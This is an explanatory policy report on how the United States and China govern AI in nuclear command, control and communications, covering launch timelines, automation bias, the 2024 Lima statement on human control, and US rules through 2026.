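# The United States, China and the Rules for AI in Nuclear Command

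## Nuclear command, AI and the two rivals

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn a government of nuclear attack, inform its leader and carry the leader's orders to nuclear forces. The United States and China are both modernising their NC3. They also lead the world in artificial intelligence and are building it into their armed forces. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement leaves much unsettled, because that decision is one step in a long process and software can be used at nearly every other step.

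The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Many ordinary military sensors and networks feed into these systems or could. American doctrine divides the work into five functions: looking after the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the president has decided.

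China publishes principles for its nuclear forces but few operational details, and much less is public about its chain of command than about that of the United States. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws its outline of the Chinese chain from a report for an American research institute. According to that report, orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely run from the Central Military Commission, which heads China's armed forces, straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns.

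### From sensor to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs that chain minute by minute for a Russian missile attack, starting when the missiles leave the ground. The timeline is an expert's estimate, not an official document. Bruce Blair had served as a missile launch officer and became a critic of the system.

Within about a minute, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of a rising missile and sends the data to warning teams at several command centres. The teams then work out whether the heat comes from a missile, what kind it is, and where it is heading. A trained model could classify such signals faster than people can, and might pick out faint ones. It could learn from many test flights and space launches but from no real nuclear attack, so its accuracy in the most important case would depend on simulation.

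By the fourth minute, the teams at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack) and US Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a nuclear threat to North America exists. Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. This later detection matters because a warning counts as a viable threat only when two independent sources, working on different physical principles, confirm it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, describes this rule.

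AI could help the assessment by combining satellite, radar and intelligence data into one picture. The Pentagon's strategy for joint command already assigns AI this task in war generally, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into the same design. But if one model merges the satellite and radar data before an analyst sees them, a fault in the model affects both, so the two sources are no longer independent.

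When confidence is medium or high, officers spend the fourth to ninth minutes reaching the president and dialling in advisers. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers as participants in this emergency conference. Blair noted that in practice some of them fail to join in time. Software could route calls around broken links and keep a running summary for latecomers.

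Around the ninth minute, the head of Strategic Command has roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, wrote that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds. AI could draft the options, estimate casualties and display both. Chambers and colleagues reported that a broadly similar display tool was in development in 2019, and noted that presidents already get better visual aids for hurricanes. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that going further may leave commanders under pressure with a machine-generated list of options that omits the more creative human answers.

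The president then has until about the seventeenth minute to decide, which is seven minutes on the 2019 timeline and six or fewer in the worst cases Blair described in 2018. A missile launched from a submarine off the American coast can arrive within 15 minutes, leaving even less time. The president does not need anyone's consent. AI could answer questions or recommend a course of action during these minutes.

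Analysts disagree about how strongly the process pushes presidents towards launch. Chambers and colleagues argue that advisers move back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, that the president may take as long as he or she wants, and that an order to fire is possible but not the default. Blair answered that drills and checklists work against this freedom. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that the military had in practice built its procedures to push presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The two accounts are partly compatible, since Chambers and colleagues describe the president's formal freedom and Blair describes what crews and briefers rehearse. For AI, the rehearsed habits matter more than the formal rule, because a tool that saves two minutes could give the president two more minutes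 to think, or the military could build a faster procedure around it.

Once the president names an option, the Pentagon's war room asks for a code that proves the speaker's identity, which takes about half a minute. By the twentieth minute the war room has sent an order, shorter than a social media post, containing the launch time, the chosen plan, unlock codes and further authentication codes. AI could choose among surviving communication links or flag a suspicious message, though it could add little to an order this short.

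Crews in the missile silos and submarines check the codes against their own. The silo crews need about two minutes to check the codes, target and unlock their missiles, and send the launch signals. Land-based missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. Russian warheads begin to explode between minutes 27 and 30.

Much of the useful work for AI in launch systems is maintenance, done months before any launch. Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They add that analysts assume AI mainly plays a supporting role by predicting when parts will fail, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces.

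### Support and decision

All the uses above are decision support, meaning software that sorts data, makes estimates or recommends actions but leaves the choice to a person. The usual example of a system that makes the decision itself is Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automating retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the case for such systems, which is that an enemy's first strike might cripple a country's NC3 before its leader could respond, but the enemy would have no reason to try if retaliation were automatic. Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in 2019 that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Few scholars agree with them. The objection is that an automatic system can also retaliate against an attack that never happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple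 Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that weaker nuclear states, losing ground to stronger ones, may find automation attractive whatever the larger powers promise.

In a human-in-the-loop design, which falls between support and full automation, a system cannot act until a person approves. For example, a program might draft a launch order but be unable to send it until an officer has read and released it. The design guarantees human approval, but the person approving may not know whether the machine is right.

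Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Two American false alarms show the risk. In 1979 human error put a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack into the live warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system display an attack. Both times people recognised the mistake before the president faced a decision. An officer who trusted the screen would have passed the alarm up the chain of command. Those errors were fairly crude, and a modern model's fluent, confident but wrong assessment might be harder to doubt.

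Shanahan thinks the same problem can arise less visibly. AI in an ordinary intelligence system outside NC3 can shape a report that later reaches the president, who may not know that software had any part in it. This partly explains why experts disagree on how far AI has already entered nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. A year later, Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to do so. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is already there but mostly in support functions, which seems the safest reading, given the secrecy. States accept "human control", the requirement that people, not machines, decide on nuclear use, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds no consensus on what the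 phrase means or how to put it into practice.

### Why the minutes matter

Blair's timeline is so short because of launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. In his scenario, the American land-based missiles leave their silos only minutes before the warheads would hit. A 1968 Air Force history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested launching on warning as the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. Planners wrote the option into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Later administrations kept it while saying that they did not rely on it.

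They can say so because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. American submarines carry about 970 deployed warheads, and Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that submarines on patrol faced no credible threat. A president who trusts the submarines to survive can wait to see whether any warheads land before responding to a doubtful warning.

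If both sides can retaliate, neither gains by going first. Strategic stability means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Two rivals with submarines that nobody can find are fairly stable. If one side learned to track the other's submarines, the exposed side might feel pressure to fire early in a crisis or to build more missiles beforehand. Beijing also uses "strategic stability" in a wider political sense.

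The forces on each side are far from equal. Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026:

| Country | Deployed | In storage | Usable stockpile | Retired, not yet dismantled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | about 34 | 586 | 620 | none | 620 |

The Chinese figure of 34 is very uncertain. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (July 2026), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues also estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and they think it keeps nearly all of them apart from its missiles. Russia and the United States, by contrast, own almost all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert worldwide.

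China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. It has more than doubled since 2019, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that even this total would be only about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile. Such forecasts have a mixed record. In 1984 American military intelligence projected that China could have over 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200. Many in Washington see the current growth as a sprint for parity. Drawing on Chinese sources, Zhang's *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026) suggests instead that the size of the force has followed the leadership's view of who the main adversary is.

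Chambers and colleagues considered Russia the only country with enough weapons even to contemplate disarming the United States in one blow. China, with 620 warheads, still falls well short. So for now, the American president's six-minute timeline applies mostly to a Russian attack. China worries instead about whether enough of its smaller force would survive an American strike. That gives it reason to want faster warning and to fear any AI that helps the United States find its missiles.

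### A race, and the kinds of restraint

The United States and China also compete over AI itself. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists what armed forces hope to gain from it, from better intelligence analysis and targeting to quicker office work. The same general models serve the civilian economy, so a military or civilian lead may carry over to the other field. "Whoever wins AI wins," President Donald Trump said in 2026, and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Since September 2026 the Trump administration's official name for AI has been Super Intelligence. The two countries also compete over hardware, because training and running large models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. In October 2022 Washington began restricting exports to China of advanced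 AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it has revised the rules several times since. Beijing sees the restrictions as an attempt to hold China back, which makes it harder for it to trust any American proposal for restraint in military AI. Competition also pushes both militaries to adopt new systems before they have tested them fully.

Rivals can still restrain themselves through norms, confidence-building measures and arms control, which differ considerably in strength. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. One example is the expectation that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes states less likely to misread each other but does not limit weapons. China took one in September 2024, when it told the United States and France in advance that it would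 test an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, though it did not tell Japan or the Philippines. Warning analysts are less likely to mistake a test for an attack if they know it is coming. Arms control goes further by setting agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some means of checking compliance. An example is New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces until it expired in February 2026. The United States and China have never had a nuclear treaty like this with each other.

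## The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons

At a summit in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence is the closest thing the two countries have to a shared rule on AI and nuclear weapons. Officials had negotiated over it for more than a year, and experts outside government had agreed on much the same wording before they did.

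### The unofficial talks

Those experts were taking part in a Track II dialogue, meaning talks between people who do not officially represent their governments. In July 2019, Tsinghua University in Beijing hosted a forum where the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed regular discussions on AI and national security to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The two teams first met that October and had held 11 rounds of talks by January 2025, when participants described the dialogue in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

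Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue for Brookings, said the worry behind it was that each side would have a reason to cut corners if it thought the other did not understand how AI systems fail and would therefore field them without safeguards. The teams therefore began by exchanging memos on how each thought AI could go wrong. They published nothing for the first few years. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell whether the accident had happened to China or to the United States. Some combined AI with nuclear use. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

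The participants were unofficial, but some had served in government or the military. Colin Kahl, who led the American team in its later years, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden. The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels and a few members who preferred to stay anonymous, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024).

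Definitions took up much of the time. By February 2023 CISS had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and the teams had a joint interpretation of 25 terms. In August 2024 they published parallel glossaries so that readers could see where the two sides' definitions differed.

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the teams had agreed months before Lima that humans must control, and answer for, the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons. Kahl said in 2025 that the two presidents had endorsed this principle. The dialogue was not necessarily the sole source of the sentence in the 2024 statement, since Washington had made a similar promise of its own in 2022. But the dialogue could show American officials that well-connected Chinese experts did not object to the idea.

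### From refusal to agreement

The Chinese government took longer. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, press reports predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but the presidents agreed only to start government talks on AI. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggested that the two governments had barely discussed military AI with each other, and that "reactive devaluation", the tendency to value an offer less because an adversary made it, may have played a part. The United States was also offering no new concession, because its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions.

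The government talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had called the American promise "an extremely important norm of responsible behavior", and the United States was urging China and Russia to match it. Yet neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The Americans came from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and the Chinese from the foreign ministry, the party's foreign affairs office and the agencies for science, planning, industry and the internet.

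Each government then issued a readout, its own published account of the meeting. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. According to the Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China protested against American technology restrictions. Neither readout mentions nuclear weapons, but the subject had come up. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, one of the leaders of the American delegation, disclosed at a conference in June that China did not accept the American position on AI and nuclear launch. At the same conference, Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China was reluctant to discuss limits on its arsenal but might talk about other nuclear issues, including AI.

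In September 2024, China declined to sign a declaration in Seoul that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). Two months later in Lima, Xi agreed to the statement with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons.

Reporters asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, what had changed. He would not speak for Beijing, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) later gave two reasons for the delay: Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and a bilateral deal would publicly set Beijing apart from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies.

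The Lima statement also covers less than the Seoul declaration and the American promise of 2022. Those applied to "all actions" critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Lima statement applies only to the decision itself. This leaves China freer to modernise its warning and command systems, which may be why it could accept the wording, though no Chinese official has said so.

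### One sentence in two languages

The two governments signed no joint document in Lima, so the only shared text is what their separate accounts have in common. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted two accounts in English on 17 November. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) came first, and a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), followed about three and a half hours later.

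| | White House readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before the nuclear clause | "affirmed" | "stressed" | "affirmed" |
| Object of human control | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | the same words | the same words |
| Need to address the risks of AI systems | included | absent | included |
| Need for prudence in developing military AI | included | absent | included |

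"Affirmed" implies that both presidents already held the view, while "stressed" means only that they gave it weight. Neither verb creates a duty. The two missing passages matter more than the choice of verb, because without them the Chinese account contains no commitment on military AI beyond the nuclear clause. But within hours the overview listed both among the meeting's "common understandings", so the omission looks like a result of editing rather than disagreement.

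The Chinese original, reported by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, is looser than either English version. It reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. This clause ends a long sentence about AI governance that opens with "the two heads of state held", and no verb equivalent to "affirmed" or "stressed" comes directly before it. The word 应, "should", expresses the commitment. The grammar also allows a broader reading, in which the two sides should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. That would cover use itself as well as the decision to use them. Both of the ministry's English versions take the narrower meaning, which matches the American text.

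None of the versions mentions AI in the nuclear clause. Only the surrounding sentences connect the clause to AI, so the promise as worded applies equally to a crude automatic trigger that uses no AI.

### What "the decision" covers

In the American launch process, the decision is the few minutes in which the president chooses, not the steps before and after. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, makes the same distinction, saying that the presidents addressed decisions to use nuclear weapons but not the integration of AI within NC3. The word "use" narrows the promise further because it excludes raising alert levels, moving missile launchers out of their garrisons and drawing up target lists, all of which can alarm an opponent.

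States have no agreed definition of "control". The closest guide is the entries for "meaningful human control" in the two Track II glossaries. In Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), the phrase requires people to make "informed, conscious decisions", have enough information about the target and context to judge whether the action is lawful, and use a weapon that its makers have tested and its operators are trained to control. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) notes that the phrase is not an official military term in China. The Chinese experts take it to mean that humans confirm at critical points, including just before a strike, and do not rely exclusively on the judgment of sensors or weapons. Neither definition binds a government, and both concern weapons in general, but they help in assessing designs that the Lima sentence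 leaves open.

On any reading, the sentence rules out software that detects an attack, classifies it as real and launches nuclear weapons without human approval.

A system might propose a strike and carry it out unless the president cancels within two minutes. The better reading is that this design breaks the promise of human control, although a government could defend it because a person has the power to stop the launch. A president who was still waiting for advisers to join the call, or whose line had failed, would start a nuclear war without deciding anything. The design fails the Chinese experts' definition, which requires confirmation, and it fails the American one whenever nobody makes a conscious choice. A system that had to wait for the president's approval would meet both definitions, even if the president had two minutes and no information except the machine's own.

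An AI system might only classify radar tracks, labeling each object as a warhead, a satellite or debris, while people do everything else. The Lima sentence does not cover this use, because classifying a track is not a decision to use a weapon. The American promise of 2022 covers it if the classification is "critical to informing" the president, in which case a human must stay in the loop at that stage too. This is the largest practical difference between the two texts, and it concerns the use for which militaries have the most reason to want AI.

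**A pre-authorised automatic response if leaders are killed.** The Soviet Dead Hand system, also known as Perimeter, follows this logic and reportedly remains in service. Suppose a leader switches on such a system during a crisis and sets its conditions, for example nuclear explosions on national territory and no contact with the command centre. The leader has arguably made the decision in advance, as when delegating authority to a general, but the machine, unlike a general, cannot doubt the evidence that its conditions have been met. The word "maintain" also suggests control that lasts until the moment of use, which a dead leader cannot exercise. If a surviving officer had to confirm the launch, the system would satisfy the sentence, which does not specify which human must be in control.

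The fully automatic version probably breaks the promise, but the text leaves room to deny it.

### A promise that cost nothing

The most common criticism of the statement is that it ruled out something neither country was about to do. Sullivan himself gave evidence for this when, asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further, arguing that Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have considered giving the choice away. It argues that political leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give up the most important decision of their lives. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions.

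This argument is persuasive about weapons, since there is no sign that either country cancelled or redesigned anything because of the Lima statement, but it fits the diplomatic record badly. Sullivan wrote that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". If China had given up nothing by making the promise, it could have made it earlier, at Woodside, in Geneva or in Seoul. It held back for a year, which suggests that Chinese officials saw a disadvantage in endorsing an American formula or in departing from Russia's position.

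A promise that changes nothing when a government makes it can also limit that government's choices later. If Chinese planners one day want a system that retaliates automatically to guard against a disarming strike, they will have to explain away a statement their president endorsed. It is hard to say how much that would restrain them, since outsiders could not easily see what they had built.

### A human in the loop can still be wrong

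Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan (2024), researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, object on different grounds in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*. They accept that states may keep the promise but argue that this would do little to prevent an accidental war. Besides automation bias and confident errors, they point to models whose reasoning is hidden, attackers who could tamper with those models, and operators who distrust a system so much that they hesitate when speed matters. A president could have full control over the decision and still make the wrong one because of a false report. Saltini and Pan write that without a measure of the remaining danger, promises of a human in the loop offer little more than "an illusion of safety".

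Saltini and Pan would replace the rule about who decides with a rule about results, an approach borrowed from civil reactor safety regulation. In 1986 the American nuclear regulator set a target of less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release per year of reactor operation. Saltini and Pan suggest that states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch under one in ten million a year. Engineers would test a design with an event tree, which starts from a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails in turn.

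Suppose, for illustration, that a model falsely reports a missile attack once in ten years. Backup systems miss one such error in 1,000, and operators miss one in 100 of the errors that get past the backups. The yearly risk is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is ten times the limit. If the operators come to trust the machine and miss one error in ten, the risk rises to one in 100,000, even though a human is in the loop in both cases.

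The calculation is also the proposal's weakness. Each estimate has to account for the failures before it, which is hard when safeguards share a model, and neither rival would show the other its event trees. Saltini and Pan concede that confident estimates may be impossible, but they think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees on its own.

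Their criticism of the Lima sentence holds despite these difficulties. The sentence protects only the president's role in deciding on a launch, but the people who caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were assessing warnings. A state could replace all those analysts with software without breaking its commitment.

### What other states and later talks can take from it

Defenders of the statement make more modest claims for it than its critics suppose. Sullivan told reporters that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. The two governments made this statement together for the first time in Lima, which showed that China would discuss one nuclear risk even while refusing to discuss the size of its arsenal.

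The statement also gave other states something to cite, and a later UN resolution refers to it. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised human control in 2022, so China's agreement meant that four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted some version of the principle. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the proof that major powers could agree on the subject was perhaps more important than the commitment itself. Meserole had hoped for this wider influence from the start of the Track II dialogue, because earlier nuclear norms had begun between two powers and then spread.

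The 2024 statement led to little further discussion in its first 18 months. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no further talks had followed by May 2026. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to refer the subject to working-level experts, who had not yet discussed it.

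### Legal standing and the Trump administration

The Lima statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. It has no signatures, definitions, inspections or penalties, and either government can drop it without notice. It also did not bind Biden's successor. When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump team had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

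The administration later reaffirmed the American policy of human control in its May 2026 national report for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That statement covered only US policy, whereas the Lima sentence was a position shared with China. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider understanding between Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

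## AI in United States nuclear command and the rules that limit it

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so limits on AI elsewhere in American nuclear command have to come from American law and policy. In 2026 President Trump withdrew one of those limits. The military is replacing much of the equipment these limits cover.

### Replacing an old system

Much of the network dates from the Cold War. Until 2019 the Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries orders to nuclear forces. In 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote in its *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN* that "long deferred investments" had left American nuclear systems near the end of their useful lives. Correll took over Strategic Command later that year, in December. The designers of the older equipment also did not have to plan for today's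 cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

The replacement programme consists of many separate purchases, including new infrared satellites to detect launches and new aircraft to serve as flying command posts. The Navy is replacing the E-6B Mercury, the aircraft that relays orders to submarines. According to Arms Control Today's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*, senators wanted to spend more than the Pentagon had requested for fiscal 2025 to modernise the submarine links faster. At the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) hearing on Correll's nomination, a senator urged him to continue the roadmap that his predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, drew up for developing NC3 technology.

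Several offices share responsibility for the system. Strategic Command operates it, and a Pentagon under secretary manages the purchases as a group. The Air Force's Global Strike Command is responsible for 68 percent of nuclear command and control systems, according to Correll in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Nominee Wants More B-21s*. Any rule on AI therefore has to reach several organisations and their contractors.

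The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that all American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, the latest official figure (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It attributed $79 billion of that, about 8 percent, to modernising command, control, communications and early warning. The services must also keep the old systems working while they bring in the new ones. At a conference in August 2026, Correll called the whole nuclear effort a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, as Salem reported in *STRATCOM* (2026).

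### What Strategic Command wants from AI

Cotton told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans", in testimony that Shanahan quotes with approval. A year later Correll said AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they helped it analyse and interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes Correll in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

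Correll's statement is limited evidence about nuclear command because Strategic Command's mission also includes conventional global strike and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). AI could be integral to the command without being used to warn of nuclear attack. In August 2026, Correll again called for AI to give American forces an advantage in decisions and in fighting, and said the country needed to coordinate autonomous systems with human control, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

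These statements leave authority over a launch with people and support using AI in the analysis that comes before it. Neither commander publicly distinguished between, for example, software that sorts radar data and software that estimates for the president how likely an attack is, and the phrase "accelerate decision-making" could cover both.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The broadest American rule is still the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. A posture review is policy, so a president can change it without Congress. But the Trump administration restated the principle of human control in May 2026, which suggests that it has outlasted the Biden administration, which wrote the review.

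In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* summarises its nuclear rule as a ban on using AI to get around existing launch protocols. The rule's wording is in a framework issued with the memorandum, which forbade agencies to use AI to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for the same actions the 2022 posture review had covered. The framework turned the review's promise, which had not mentioned AI, into an instruction about AI.

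Two months later, in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defence authorisation act, Congress declared it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It named three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Congress also welcomed AI that could make early-warning and communications networks more secure, planning more efficient and models of ageing warheads better, provided the military takes "particular care".

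Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls Section 1638 the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as permitting AI in early warning while people keep final authority. That seems right, although the law's text presents more secure warning networks as a benefit of AI and doesn't mention letting a model judge whether an attack is real. Section 1638 is still law, but it uses the word "should" and contains no penalty, reporting duty or definition of "positive human actions".

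Policy then moved towards faster adoption. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required the Pentagon's AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated against it. The dispute did not concern nuclear command, but if suppliers cannot restrict how the military uses their models, any restrictions on using them in nuclear command have to come from the government.

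On 5 June 2026 Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework and its nuclear ban, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justified the change by calling the old memorandum outdated and saying it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". It raises no objection to human control of nuclear weapons, so the ban may have ended only because it was part of a larger package.

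The public text of the new memorandum never mentions nuclear weapons. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by early September 2026, which could contain a nuclear rule. The public text requires AI across national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That standard suits a logistics program, whose operators can notice and fix mistakes. For a missile launch, it is a much weaker safeguard than human approval beforehand, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

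Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, defends the memorandum's general approach in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards and makes commanders, who already have legal authority, accountable for the results. He also wants Congress to put the memorandum's main elements into law. Such accountability works best when people can investigate a failure and correct it, and a nuclear launch might leave no chance to do either.

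Congress has added little on nuclear command since section 1638. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Another provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to tell Congress about waivers from the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Trump's memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, also by early September.

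A firmer nuclear rule may come from the Senate. In June 2026 its Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would ban AI and autonomous systems from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. Liang notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. The House committee's version was sparer and deferred more to the Pentagon. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026.

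### Which steps the rules cover

The rules differ most at the beginning of the launch process, where AI is most useful and hardest to check.

| Rule | Warning of attack | Drafting options | The president's choice | Carrying out the order | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture review | human in the loop where critical | human in the loop where critical | human in the loop | human in the loop where critical | policy; a president can change it |
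| October 2024 memorandum and framework | same, applied to AI | same, applied to AI | same, applied to AI | same, applied to AI | withdrawn |
| Section 1638 | AI welcome for network security, with care | AI welcome in planning, with care | assumes that the president decides | "positive human actions" | law, without penalties |
| June 2026 memorandum | general standards only | general standards only | general standards only | general standards only | in force; annex classified |
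| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | no nuclear ban | no nuclear ban | AI banned | no separate nuclear ban | not law |

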